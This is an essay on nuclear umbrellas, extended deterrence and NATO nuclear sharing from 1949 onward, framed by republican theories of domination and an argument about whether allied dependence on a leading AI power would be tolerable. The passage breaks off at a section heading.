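# Nuclear umbrellas, allied dependence and the idea of an "AI umbrella"

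## Nuclear umbrellas and the idea of domination

A nuclear umbrella is the protection one state gets from another's nuclear weapons. The protector threatens to retaliate for an attack on its ally, with nuclear weapons if need be. Strategists call this extended deterrence. The United States has made this threat on behalf of its European allies since the early years of the 1949 North Atlantic Treaty, and it later gave similar assurances to several allies in Asia. More than thirty states now rely on the American umbrella, and all of them have promised by treaty not to build nuclear weapons.

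States under a nuclear umbrella depend for their survival, at least in part, on a choice that a foreign president would make. Political theorists use the word "domination" for living under a power that someone else could use at will. Scholars disagree about whether the umbrella is a case of it. The disagreement has begun to matter outside nuclear policy because the umbrella can serve as a precedent. If free countries can tolerate this much dependence on a stronger ally, perhaps they can also tolerate depending on one for advanced artificial intelligence.

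### What the protector promises

Extended deterrence covers a state's allies, unlike homeland deterrence, by which a state protects its own territory. Lübkemeier (2025), in *Mapping the Realm of the Unknown*, a working paper for the German research institute SWP, explains the difference by comparing Hawaii with Europe, both an ocean away from the American mainland. No president needs to promise to defend Hawaii, since everybody knows that Washington would treat an attack on it as an attack on the United States. Europe needs an explicit pledge, and the pledge is conditional, because a president's first duty is to the survival of the United States. Lübkemeier therefore says that allies have a nuclear commitment, not a nuclear guarantee.

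The US commitment is carefully worded. According to *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (Rühle, 2026), the United States promises only that it "will not rule out a nuclear response" to an attack on its allies. Michael Rühle, who worked on NATO's international staff for over thirty years, thinks it naive to ask whether a president would trade New York for London, since the answer would always be no. In his view, the threat can still work as one part of a broader political, military and economic relationship.

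The remaining question is credibility, meaning how likely an adversary or an ally thinks it is that the protector would carry out its threat. Lübkemeier describes a triangle in which the adversary must believe the commitment, the protector must be able to tolerate its risk, and the ally must find it reassuring. He adds that in NATO's history it has sometimes been harder to reconcile the protector's tolerance for risk with the ally's need for reassurance than to convince the adversary.

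Fears of abandonment and entrapment recur in that history. Abandonment means the protector fails to help an ally in need, and entrapment means one party is dragged into a war over the other's interests. Either party can fear entrapment. The protector may fear that a local quarrel will end in a nuclear exchange, and the ally may fear that its territory will become the battlefield in a contest between larger powers.

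Small signals can provoke fears of abandonment and entanglement. The Strategist's *Extended (nuclear?) deterrence* (2019), a commentary from Australia, describes a dispute over wording. Some American officials prefer "extended deterrence", while a number of allied officials want "extended nuclear deterrence". To the allied side, dropping "nuclear" looks like a form of abandonment, while some in Washington see the longer phrase as an unnecessary entanglement. The commentary concedes that the American commitments were robust under either wording, so the officials were really arguing about confidence.

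### Who is under the umbrella

States that base their defence on nuclear weapons do so from one of three positions.

Most allies under a nuclear umbrella own no nuclear weapons and have no part in delivering any. They include Japan, South Korea, Australia and most members of NATO. The United States no longer keeps nuclear weapons in Asia, so its allies there rely on American submarines, long-range missiles and aircraft that could fly in during a crisis.

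A smaller group takes part in nuclear sharing, the NATO arrangement in which allies host American nuclear bombs and would deliver some of them with their own aircraft and crews. NTI's *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection* puts about 100 of these bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. Sharing gives these countries a role in a nuclear war, and NATO also gives its members a forum for discussing nuclear plans. But the bombs stay under American operational control and the US president makes the final decision, so these countries are still under the umbrella.

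The remaining position is to own nuclear weapons, as nine states do: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) lists West Germany, Italy, Norway, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan among the countries that considered or started weapons programmes between the 1950s and the 1970s. All of these except Taiwan are under the American umbrella today. Washington extended the umbrella partly to keep allies from acquiring their own weapons.

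American officials give only a round number for the countries under their nuclear umbrella. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Extended Deterrence and Regional Nuclear Capabilities* (2026) reports that the stated goal is to extend deterrence to "over 30" allies and partners, and notes that some countries with American defence commitments may or may not be among them. Norwegian People's Aid, which supports a global ban on nuclear weapons, names 33 umbrella states in its *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026). Of these, 32 rely on the United States and one, Belarus, relies on Russia.

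| Arrangement | States |
|---|---|
| NATO members that host US bombs (5) | Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye |
| Other NATO members without nuclear weapons (24) | Albania, Bulgaria, Canada, Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden |
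| Bilateral arrangement with the United States (3) | Australia, Japan, South Korea |
| Arrangement with Russia (1) | Belarus |

The number of countries under a nuclear umbrella changes as alliances change. SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, listed 28 NATO members and the same three Pacific allies, 31 in all. Sweden has since joined NATO. New Zealand lost its protection in the 1980s, when the United States suspended its defence commitment after a dispute over nuclear policy. The United States has made no such commitment to Taiwan and keeps its position deliberately ambiguous.

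Whether Belarus is under a nuclear umbrella is contested. Rühle does not count its arrangement with Moscow as extended deterrence, because the government in Minsk seems to have little say in it. For him, then, extended deterrence requires that the ally have some say, so how much say the American allies have is more than a technical matter.

The American commitment is less settled than the table suggests. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2026 National Defense Strategy did not explicitly mention extended deterrence and referred to allies taking "primary responsibility" for their own defence. However, according to Rühle, the Trump administration has explicitly said that extended deterrence will continue.

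### Domination

The usual illustration of domination is a slave with a kind master. The master feeds him well, never beats him and lets him do more or less as he likes, but could sell him tomorrow, and no court or neighbour would stop the sale. Theorists in the republican tradition, which goes back to Rome and is unrelated to the American party, hold that this slave is unfree because the master has the power to interfere with him, even if he never uses it. They reject the definition of freedom as the absence of interference because they think it absurdly implies that the slave is free while the master stays kind.

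Philip Pettit is the best-known modern defender of the view. Pettit (2016) argues in *The Globalized Republican Ideal* that a person is free in a choice to the extent that nobody else has a power of arbitrary interference in it, meaning the ability to interfere intentionally without that person's permission or control. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or deceiving somebody about what the options are. A person is dominated when subject to such a power, even if it is never used. Pettit's rough test is whether people can look each other in the eye without reason for fear or deference.

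Domination differs from coercion, and each can occur without the other. A kind master coerces nobody on an ordinary day but still dominates his slaves. A government coerces people when it collects taxes, but Pettit would say that it does not dominate its citizens if they impose the terms on which it acts. A citizen who loses an argument about where to build a prison can then attribute the result to bad luck under rules she helps control, rather than to a hostile will.

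Inequality also differs from domination. A poor tenant and a rich landlord are unequal, but if the law fixes the rent and forbids eviction without cause, the landlord has little power to interfere at will. A slave might eat exactly what his master eats and still be dominated. For Pettit, equal shares are a matter of how things happen to stand, while freedom from domination must hold even if the stronger party's attitude changes.

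Of the three, agreed delegation of power is the hardest to distinguish from domination, and it is the one that matters for alliances. People often hand over power to surgeons, pilots and lawyers. Delegation in the full sense leaves the person who delegates with some control, because she sets the terms, can see how the agent uses the power, and can take it back. Pettit allows for this between states, since a constraint that a state accepts by treaty does not count against its freedom in the way an imposed one does. But consent alone does not rule out domination. Someone who signed himself into lifelong service with no way out would have consented, but he would still be subject to another person's will.

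Pettit extends the idea of domination from persons to peoples. A people that controls its own government may still be dominated from abroad, by a stronger state, a corporation or an international body. In one of his examples, which closely resembles a nuclear umbrella, an agency threatens to withhold important assistance unless a government takes the option the agency prefers. A protector seldom needs to invade or blockade an ally, and failing to rescue somebody is not obviously interference, but a threat to withdraw protection would make any policy the protector disliked riskier for the ally. Lübkemeier says that a protector has more leverage over an ally that remains without nuclear weapons. Pettit's test for relations between states is whether their representatives can speak frankly to one another, without any of them having to speak as a supplicant.

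Pettit thinks the domination of one state by another matters because citizens who control their state lose part of that control when an outsider can impose its will on the state. He sees nothing bad in the domination of a corporate body as such, so his concern covers only states that represent their people. *The Domination of States* (2016) contests this limit, arguing that whoever dominates a state also dominates its people, whether or not the state represents them. It also denies that gains in individuals' freedom can justify dominating a state, which is a serious obstacle for anyone who would defend an umbrella purely by its good results.

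In the best-known objection to the republican view, Gerald Gaus imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who kept a battery of missiles in working order as a hobby throughout the 1990s and never fired one. Gaus granted that the general made everyone a little less secure, but found it absurd to say that the general also made everyone less free, as Pettit's definition seems to require. If the mere capacity to interfere is enough for domination, every nuclear-armed state dominates nearly everyone on earth, and nuclear umbrellas are not a special case.

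Republican theorists have answered in two ways. Frank Lovett and Christopher McCammon restrict domination to social relationships, in which one party has to take the other's likely reactions into account. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* rejects that restriction and accepts the awkward result that the general threatens people's freedom. It argues that the example reveals a lack of institutions to control him. The choice between these answers matters less for alliances, since allies and protectors plainly have a relationship and allied governments weigh Washington's reactions, as when officials worry over a missing adjective. On the second view, such attentiveness is a common symptom of domination but not what domination consists in, and people also pay close attention to friends and business partners.

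### From the umbrella to artificial intelligence

The argument from nuclear weapons to AI concerns a world in which one state, or the companies inside it, has the most capable systems and its allies have nothing comparable. "AI umbrella" is a loose label for proposals under which allies would rely on that state's advanced AI, either for protection or for access. The argument has four steps:

1. The survival of allied states depends on a decision that they do not control.
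2. Most of these states accept this, and it is widely thought tolerable.
3. Dependence on a benevolent leader in advanced AI would be similar in the respects that matter.
4. So that dependence would be tolerable too.

The first premise depends on how much influence allies have over nuclear plans and nuclear use. The main evidence is the arrangements they obtained when they asked for a share in the decision. NATO built nuclear sharing and consultation in the 1960s, while Japan and South Korea had more limited arrangements for decades before pressing for more. Being able to refuse to fly a nuclear mission is a kind of control, though a different kind from being able to order one. An ally that fears entrapment will value the ability to refuse more than an ally that fears abandonment.

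For the second premise, acceptance is easier to document than tolerability. Norwegian People's Aid records that 31 of the 33 umbrella states publicly chose to keep the arrangement in 2025, when they voted in the UN General Assembly against the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty forbids members to own such weapons, host them or help others to have them. It has more support outside the alliances, and 99 of the world's 197 states had signed or joined it by the end of that year. Governments may also accept an arrangement because every alternative looks worse. The evidence on how willing the acceptance has been includes allied protests in the 1980s, New Zealand's refusal and its consequences, Europe's present search for a second protector, and growing talk of national nuclear weapons in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea. Scholars have debated since the Cold War whether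 allies consent or merely submit, and that debate also concerns this premise.

The third premise depends on what has made the nuclear umbrella bearable, which may be the treaties, the troops stationed abroad, the shared enemy or the possibility of leaving. It also depends on whether an AI arrangement would have the same features. The evidence on AI is recent and consists of the proposals for such arrangements and the events of 2026, when the United States cut off its allies' access to advanced AI models and then restored it.

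The word "benevolent" in that premise needs care, because the kind master is benevolent too. A republican can accept all the facts about the umbrella and still say that American goodwill does not reduce the domination. A defender of the conclusion could reply that allies have enough control for the umbrella to count as delegation. Alternatively, they could admit the domination and argue that it is worth accepting for its benefits, but they would then have to show that the same is true of AI.

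## 1949–1961: protection is promised and doubted

The American commitment to allies rests on treaties that let the protector choose its response. In Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, the members agreed that an armed attack on any of them in Europe or North America "shall be considered an attack against them all". Each agreed to assist the member attacked by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force".

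CEPA's *NATO's Response to Aggression*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, traces this wording to an American fear of entrapment. The United States drafted the clause so that aggressive European action could not drag it into a war, and so that it would not have to defend the European colonies, which then covered much of the globe.

Japan got less from the security treaty it signed on 8 September 1951, the same day as the peace treaty that was to end the American occupation ("The World and Japan" Database, 1951). Japan granted the United States the right to keep forces "in and about Japan". The treaty provided only that these forces "may be utilized" for Japan's security, so the United States took on no duty to defend the country. Of all the early treaties, this one comes closest to the republican picture of domination, because the United States could defend Japan or decline to, as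 it pleased.

South Korea signed a mutual defence treaty with the United States in October 1953, shortly after the Korean War armistice, and Japan signed a replacement for its 1951 treaty in January 1960. In both treaties, each party accepts that an armed attack on the other in the treaty area would endanger its own security, and promises to respond in accordance with its constitutional processes. The 1960 treaty covers only territories under Japan's administration, so Japan does not have to defend the American mainland. Malaya (2025), in a Philippine law journal, points out that the American treaties with Japan, South Korea, Australia and NATO all refer to constitutional processes. The US constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, so a reluctant president could cite that phrase as a reason for delay.

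None of these treaties contains the word "nuclear" or "atomic". They all leave Washington to decide whether American help would include a nuclear strike.

### The nuclear promise and Soviet missiles

The nuclear promise came from American strategy. The nuclear analyst Joshua Pollack writes in *Thomas Schelling* (Arms Control Wonk, 2017) that Western governments presumed a full-scale Soviet invasion would defeat NATO's armies in Europe. They had no answer to a move on West Berlin, an enclave deep inside East Germany.

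In 1954 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, announced the policy that became known as massive retaliation. The United States would not try to match Soviet forces wherever they might attack, but would instead threaten to respond with its nuclear arsenal. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, recalls that Dulles did not want the enemy to know in advance when, where or how the United States would react. Washington would also reserve the decision on whether to act at all. This left allies as well as adversaries unsure what the United States would do.

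The threat carried fairly little risk while the Soviet Union could do little harm to American territory. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and in 1957 it tested a missile with enough range to reach the United States. A president who ordered a strike on Moscow over an invasion of West Germany would now put American cities at risk. Doubt about the threat grew faster than the Soviet missile force. In 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told an American visitor that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically" if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin. Schelling supposes that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles able to hit Washington at the time.

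### De Gaulle asks Kennedy

People usually remember French president Charles de Gaulle's doubt as the question of whether an American president would trade New York for Paris. He made a longer argument to John F. Kennedy, who visited Paris from 31 May to 2 June 1961. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961), an American summary released with some passages removed, gives the main steps.

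De Gaulle said that nobody questioned the need for the alliance, but he objected to its organisation, which dated from a time when the United States had a near monopoly of nuclear weapons and the European powers were weak. He argued that because the United States and the Soviet Union could now destroy each other, the United States would find it extremely difficult to decide to use nuclear weapons, above all against a purely conventional attack. He expected it to use them only where it felt its own territory directly threatened, and he thought the same was true of the Soviet Union and would be true of France.

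Kennedy replied that the defence of Europe and the defence of the United States were the same thing, because losing Europe's resources and manpower to an enemy would mean certain defeat. Washington had put troops in Europe partly so that any attack on the allies would be "physically and automatically" an attack on the United States. De Gaulle answered, "Since you say so, Mr. President, I believe you," but asked whether one could be certain. Europe did not know at what point the United States would use nuclear weapons, and he thought that in Kennedy's place he would not know either. He could therefore doubt the promise without thinking Kennedy insincere, since even a well-meaning protector may be unable to predict its own choice.

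Kennedy then asked how France, once it had nuclear weapons, would convince the Germans that it would use them on Germany's behalf. If France could doubt the United States, Germany could doubt France, and so on without end. De Gaulle replied that the Rhine is much narrower than the Atlantic, so France might feel more closely tied to Germany's defence than the United States felt to France's. Kennedy still had a fair point, because countries such as Italy, Turkey and Greece would have to depend on somebody else's guarantee whatever France did.

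France and Britain were the two allies that built their own nuclear weapons. Doubt about the umbrella cannot have been Britain's reason, because its government decided to build a bomb in 1947, two years before the North Atlantic Treaty and after Congress had ended wartime nuclear cooperation. Britain tested its first weapon in 1952. French governments began secret work on a bomb in the 1950s, before de Gaulle returned to power in 1958, and France first tested a weapon in February 1960. De Gaulle's argument to Kennedy therefore justified a programme he had inherited. Both countries are cases in a book by the political scientist Alexander Lanoszka. According to a review from the Dutch institute HCSS, one of the book's propositions is that alliances might not keep allies from seeking nuclear weapons.

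Allies that had nuclear weapons, or would soon have a force of them, were also consulted more closely. A second U.S. State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961) covers the closing session, where de Gaulle said that France would have "a modest nuclear force". Kennedy extended to France a promise that his predecessor had given to Britain. He would consult Paris before using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, unless an attack were so imminent that American survival was threatened. That exception covers some of the cases in which an ally would most want to be consulted. De Gaulle wanted the three nuclear powers to settle such questions among themselves and to consult the other allies on matters that concerned them directly. Kennedy worried that non-nuclear members, among them Turkey and Germany, would feel that they had no voice in their own security.

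### How much credibility deterrence needs

A small calculation shows how a doubtful threat can still work. Suppose that an adversary would gain 10 from a successful attack, in whatever units it cares about, and that nuclear retaliation would cost it 200. The adversary does not know whether retaliation will come, so it multiplies the cost by the chance. It has reason to hold back when

p × C > G

where p is the chance of retaliation, C is the cost of retaliation to the attacker, and G is the gain. With these figures, p has to exceed 10 ÷ 200, or 5%. At 4% the expected cost is 8 and the attack pays. At 6% the expected cost is 12 and the attack does not pay.

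The chance of retaliation needed to deter an attack rises with the attacker's potential gain. If the gain were 40 and retaliation would inflict a loss of 200, that chance would have to exceed 20%. A milder response also raises the threshold, because the attacker would lose less, but it may be easier to believe. If a president had a 4% chance of ordering a massive strike that inflicts a loss of 200, the attacker's expected loss would be 8. If the same president had a 30% chance of ordering a limited strike that inflicts a loss of 60, the expected loss would be 18. The limited strike would then be the stronger deterrent, which is the argument for having responses short of all-out war.

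Denis Healey, Britain's defence minister from 1964 to 1970, told the American broadcaster WGBH that the Germans had not wanted to move away from massive retaliation. He said his American counterpart, Robert McNamara, had wanted to defend Europe without any nuclear weapons.

By the same arithmetic, a small national force could help deter an attack. If French retaliation would inflict a loss of only 50 on the Soviet Union, a 20% chance of it would balance a gain of 10, and the Soviet Union might well think France more likely than the United States to retaliate for an attack on France. Schelling mentions a version of this argument in a footnote and notes its weakness, that a French strike would expose France to mortal attack in return. Some French commentators proposed a legal arrangement that would put the force beyond civilian control, so that nobody could decide against retaliating.

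These numbers are invented, and the model assumes an adversary who calculates and estimates the chance correctly. But it helps explain Healey's best-known remark. *Extended Deterrence, Assurance, and Reassurance in the Pacific* (Rapp-Hooper and Brooks, 2013) quotes him as saying that 5% credibility of American retaliation is enough to deter the Russians, while reassuring the Europeans takes 95%. His percentages were not measurements, and the 5% above matches his only because of the figures chosen for the example.

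A 6% chance that the protector will carry out its threat is enough to deter the adversary, because the loss would be enormous. But if the adversary attacked anyway, the ally would face a 94% chance that the protector did not carry out its threat. The ally also has to trust that the adversary has weighed its gains and losses as expected, since a gain of 13 instead of 10 would make the attack worthwhile.

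An ally cannot tell from thirty years of peace whether its protector would retaliate, because an adversary holds back whether the chance of retaliation is 6% or 96%. The ally could find out only in a war. Meanwhile, a new president or a new Soviet missile can change the ally's estimate even if the adversary behaves no differently. Allies can therefore stay anxious for as long as the alliance lasts, even if deterrence never fails.

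In *Healey is Wrong*, Santoro and Glosserman (2016) argued that Healey's percentages no longer described the problem, because American allies had come to trust Washington's promise and now worried that adversaries did not believe it. In their account, a Japanese participant in a strategic discussion said he was confident that the United States would retaliate for a North Korean attack, but added: "The problem is I won't care. I'll be dead." Healey's percentages leave out his concern that retaliation comes only after the ally has been attacked. Santoro and Glosserman's claim that allies felt reassured has held up less well. *NATO 3.0*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes a US administration that has not ruled out military force to take Greenland from a NATO ally, even as it insists that its nuclear commitment is unchanged.

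### Schelling's two answers

Schelling thought the problem with threatening to fight for another country was that the protector could always change its mind. His general remedy was for the protector to give up choices. He argued that all American deterrence overseas depends on "surrendering and destroying options" that the United States might find too attractive in an emergency.

An ally can sometimes take away its protector's option of staying out of a war. Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader on Taiwan, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island just off the Chinese mainland. Evacuating them under fire would have been so difficult that they would have had to fight if attacked, and Schelling thought the United States would probably have had no choice but to help them. He called the move shrewd from Chiang's point of view, but it also brought the United States closer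 to entrapment.

The protector usually stationed its own troops abroad as a tripwire. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) defines a tripwire force as one too small to shift the local balance enough to stop or significantly slow an attack. Schelling's example was the garrison in Berlin, where 7,000 of the 12,000 allied troops were American. "Bluntly, they can die," he wrote, and their deaths would make it very hard for the United States to stay out. *Credible Commitments*, a university lecture, adds that such troops work like plate glass, since an attacker cannot get past them without visible force. Kennedy made the tripwire argument when he told de Gaulle why American soldiers were in Europe.

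Scholars disagree about whether tripwires work. *The Truth About Tripwires* argues that small deployments do not deter aggression. A dissertation by Slack finds that tripwires make conventional war less likely when the protector can send a second wave of forces, but that determined attackers turn to lesser methods that do not trip the wire. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, describes a range of probabilities rather than a tripwire that must either work or fail, and in the calculation above a modest probability can be enough.

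Tripwire troops give the ally something the treaties do not, because they make it harder for the protector to back out. In republican terms, they check the protector's power to abandon the ally. But the host has to accept foreign troops under foreign command, and it can hardly stay out of a war that begins with an attack on them. The protector can also withdraw the troops, or threaten to.

De Gaulle thought that integrated command did even greater harm. He told Kennedy that Europe had no national defence, only integrated defence under the Americans. A group of French generals had recently revolted, and he largely blamed this system for their state of mind, because under it they no longer felt directly answerable to their own government. He added that NATO had not encouraged the revolt. France left the integrated command in 1966.

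Schelling's other answer was what he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". In a passage that Pollack quotes, such a threat takes the form "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." Even if a protector cannot persuade anyone that its president would calmly choose national suicide, it can create a situation in which a war might get out of hand through an accident, a breakdown in decision-making or a third party's action. Pollack finds this idea applied to Europe in a 1962 article by Schelling, which argued that American nuclear weapons near the front were valuable less for winning a land battle than for making an invasion likelier to lead to a local nuclear exchange and then to an all-out one. If a chance of a few per cent is enough to deter, disorder could create that chance without any president having to decide on nuclear war.

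The allies had little control over such a risk, and the fighting would begin on their territory. De Gaulle described to Kennedy a war in which Soviet and American tactical weapons laid waste to western and central Europe while both superpowers remained unscathed. He also doubted that the war would stop there. A higher chance of escalation makes an attack less likely but worse for the ally if it comes.

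Kennedy wanted to reduce the chance that a local clash over Berlin would lead to the use of nuclear weapons. He told de Gaulle that this might happen because some American battalions and even companies had them, and he wanted stronger conventional forces and tighter control. Washington considered this prudent, but de Gaulle took talk of raising the nuclear threshold to mean that the United States had decided not to use the weapons in every case.

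Another possibility was to give allies some control of the weapons. Schelling reports serious suggestions that German troops should have direct control of nuclear weapons, on the theory that they would be less reluctant than Americans to use them early in a war and that Soviet leaders knew it. Kennedy told de Gaulle that the United States was considering transferring some atomic weapons to NATO control, and asked who would then give the order to use them. De Gaulle replied that nobody believed any country would place its atomic weapons in the hands of others, and that France would not either.

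## 1962–1969: NATO builds nuclear sharing and consultation

When Kennedy and de Gaulle argued about who should hold NATO's nuclear weapons, American warheads had been arriving in Europe for almost seven years. The allies had agreed on rules for them in December 1957, soon after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Under these rules, according to *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023), the United States kept custody of the warheads and only the president could release them, though he could delegate that power to NATO's supreme commander, an American general. Until they were released, the warheads had to be kept apart from the aircraft and missiles that would carry them.

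In practice, some allies had the physical means to start a nuclear war, although the agreements gave them no power to do so. In late 1960 Congressman Chet Holifield and other members of a committee on atomic energy toured the bases. Sorg describes what they saw in Germany in *Understanding Foreign Deployed Nuclear Weapons*, a doctoral dissertation at the Hertie School in Berlin. Aircraft stood in the open, loaded with nuclear bombs and ready to leave within 15 minutes. A single American officer, often young and on his first deployment, guarded two of them at a time. If somebody tried to use a bomb without authority, he was supposed to report it on a telephone that the host country's personnel controlled. In Britain, a congressman found that British officers held both the American and the British keys to the Thor missile.

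Kennedy paused new deployments, and in 1962 the United States introduced electronic locks for the weapons. As a result, allies were losing their unintended control of the bombs while asking for a formal share in the decisions.

### The Athens Guidelines

Giving allies a veto over American nuclear weapons would have reduced their risk of entrapment, but it would also have weakened deterrence, because any one of fifteen governments could have blocked their use. *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a study of how NATO expected to decide on nuclear use, adds that the Americans worried most about delay in answering a surprise attack. Its title comes from the strategist Klaus Knorr, but the Canadian foreign minister Lester Pearson had suggested a similar slogan, "No annihilation without consultation", in 1954 after Dulles's speech on massive retaliation. Some governments were wary of having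 any say. In the mid-1950s, Danish officials feared that if the public knew Denmark could influence the decision, it would press the government to oppose nuclear use.

In Athens in May 1962, NATO ministers approved a compromise, the Athens Guidelines, which tied consultation to how much time a war would leave for it. If the Soviet Union launched an unmistakable nuclear attack on Western Europe, nobody expected to consult. After a conventional attack, or a smaller nuclear one, the United States and Britain would consult the allies. They also promised to consult about using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world "if time permits", a phrase that the National Security Archive (2005), a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, calls "the usual loophole". Any proposal to use the weapons would go to NATO's council, where each ally could give its view. According to Kristensen and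 colleagues, special weight would go to the views of the countries that supplied the warheads, those that supplied the aircraft or missiles, and those from whose territory the weapons would be used.

The allies gained information and a promise of supply, but the non-nuclear members gained no right to decide. Harold Watkinson, Britain's defence minister, told Parliament a few days later that these members now had greater assurance that the weapons "on which their defence depends will be available" (Hansard, 1962). The Press' *Nuclear Arms* (1962), a newspaper report from that April, explained that European governments also wanted a guarantee against a unilateral American reduction. The allies at Athens feared abandonment at least as much as entrapment.

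Five months later the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Washington barely consulted its NATO allies. To end the crisis, Kennedy secretly agreed to withdraw American Jupiter missiles from Turkey without asking the Turkish government.

### The Multilateral Force

The United States also considered shared ownership. At Athens, Secretary of State Dean Rusk offered sea-based missiles for a multilateral NATO force. In the version that governments discussed from 1963, members would jointly own 25 surface ships with eight Polaris missiles each. Sailors from several countries would crew every ship so that no government could take one for itself. The United States would keep a veto over firing the missiles.

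Knorr tried to work out who would give the order to launch. In peacetime all fifteen members would decide by consensus, and in wartime five of them would decide by majority vote. The three non-nuclear countries among the five could therefore outvote the United States and Britain and launch the missiles, and nobody could believe that Washington would accept that. General Lauris Norstad, who had just retired as NATO's supreme commander, proposed a smaller group, also with majority voting, in which an outvoted country could withhold its own nuclear forces except those it had already committed to NATO.

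Washington would have found a unanimity rule easier to accept, but it would have let any member block the force's use. That veto would have covered only the force's 200 missiles, and the United States could still have fired thousands of its own weapons. In either case the allies could not have ordered a launch that Washington opposed. They would have gained part ownership, which some governments, especially West Germany's, valued for its own sake. The Soviet Union objected to any scheme that brought West Germany closer to nuclear weapons, and France and Britain disliked the plan for their own reasons. The Johnson administration abandoned it.

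### The Nuclear Planning Group

In May 1965 McNamara proposed a special committee of defence ministers to study how allies could take a larger part in nuclear policy. The proposal led to the Nuclear Planning Group, which NATO founded in 1966. NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group* (2017), a collection from the alliance's archives, describes the change as a gradual move from debates about allied ownership and control towards consultation.

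The Nuclear Planning Group first met in Washington in April 1967, with seven members. The United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany had permanent seats, and other eligible allies took turns in the remaining three for a year at a time. The permanent seat partly compensated West Germany for the abandoned plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet. Today every ally except France belongs.

The group's strength was peacetime planning. A defence minister could learn what weapons the Americans had, question the plans for using them and object years before a war. According to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, the group was never meant to decide whether to use nuclear weapons in a war. During the Cold War, the Defence Planning Committee would have held that discussion, and governments deliberately kept the procedure vague because a precise rule would have exposed their disagreements. NATO now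 describes the group's role more broadly, as a forum for consultation and decision-making "in peacetime, crisis and conflict".

Kristensen and colleagues doubt that consultation would work in wartime. They find it hard to imagine all the allies agreeing on nuclear use unless one of them had already suffered a nuclear attack, or having time for high-level talks once a full-scale exchange had begun. Consultation is most likely in a slow crisis. In republican terms, it gives the allies a voice in how the protector prepares to use its power, but not control over that power.

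### France leaves the command

De Gaulle did not want France to join an American-led fleet or committee. In 1966 he withdrew France from NATO's integrated military command. Foreign troops left France and NATO moved its headquarters from Paris to Brussels, but France remained a party to the North Atlantic Treaty. NATO planners treated the French nuclear force as mostly irrelevant, although the allies acknowledged in the 1974 Ottawa Declaration that it contributed to overall deterrence.

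France left much of the arrangement peacefully, and the United States did not punish it by cancelling the treaty's promise of help. But France had its own bomb, and a Soviet army would have had to cross West Germany to reach it, so France could count on a good deal of American protection whether it cooperated or not. West Germany had the same legal right to leave but neither of these advantages, and it could not have borne the consequences of leaving.

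### How nuclear sharing works

The American nuclear stockpile in Europe has fallen from a peak of more than 7,000 weapons in 1971 to roughly a hundred bombs. The procedure for them has six steps.

1. The United States signs a stockpile agreement with each host, which covers storage, custody, security and release. The two countries' armed forces then work out the details in a classified technical agreement. The one with Italy has the codename Stone Ax.
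2. In peacetime the bombs lie in vaults that sink into the floors of hardened aircraft shelters, with room for four bombs in each. Where an allied air force has the nuclear mission, an American squadron at its base guards and maintains them. NATO states that the United States keeps "absolute control and custody".
3. Electronic locks, called permissive action links, combine a code with hardware on or inside the weapon. The most modern ones need a code of 6 or 12 digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. A host that seized a bomb would therefore still lack the means to set it off as designed.
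4. NATO said in 2022 that a nuclear mission needs explicit political approval from the Nuclear Planning Group, as well as authorisation from the US president and the British prime minister. Kristensen and colleagues find it unclear why a British prime minister would have to authorise the release of American bombs.
5. Release of the bombs is up to the US president. If the order comes, the American squadron hands them over to the host's air force.
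6. The host's own crews fly the mission in their own aircraft, and conventional aircraft from other allies support them. NATO practises this every year in an exercise called Steadfast Noon, without live weapons.

Turkey is the only host whose own crews have no regular role in delivering the weapons, though American crews would also deliver them from one of Italy's two bases. The 2023 estimates by Kristensen and colleagues were as follows.

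| Base | Estimated US bombs | Who would fly them |
|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel, Belgium | 10–15 | Belgian crews |
| Büchel, Germany | 10–15 | German crews |
| Volkel, Netherlands | 10–15 | Dutch crews |
| Ghedi, Italy | 10–15 | Italian crews |
| Aviano, Italy | 20–30 | American crews |
| Incirlik, Turkey | 20–30 | American crews, who would have to fly in |

The figures total 80 to 120 bombs, about half of which are at the two bases where Americans would fly the missions. Turkey does not let the United States permanently base aircraft for this mission at Incirlik, so in a crisis the United States would have to either fly aircraft in or move the bombs. Turkish F-16s have only a contingency role.

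The weapon is now the B61-12, a bomb with a guided tail that has replaced older versions of the B61. *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at 100 to 120 and reports signs that some may have gone to the American air base at Lakenheath, England. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 estimate reflects that doubt, giving six or seven bases in five or six countries. Britain plans to buy F-35A aircraft and join the sharing arrangement in the mid-2030s, and Poland has asked for a larger role. A NATO official quoted in UK Defence Journal's *NATO issues first nuclear statement in message to Moscow* described the United States in 2026 as "fully leaning in" to the mission.

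### Where a host can refuse

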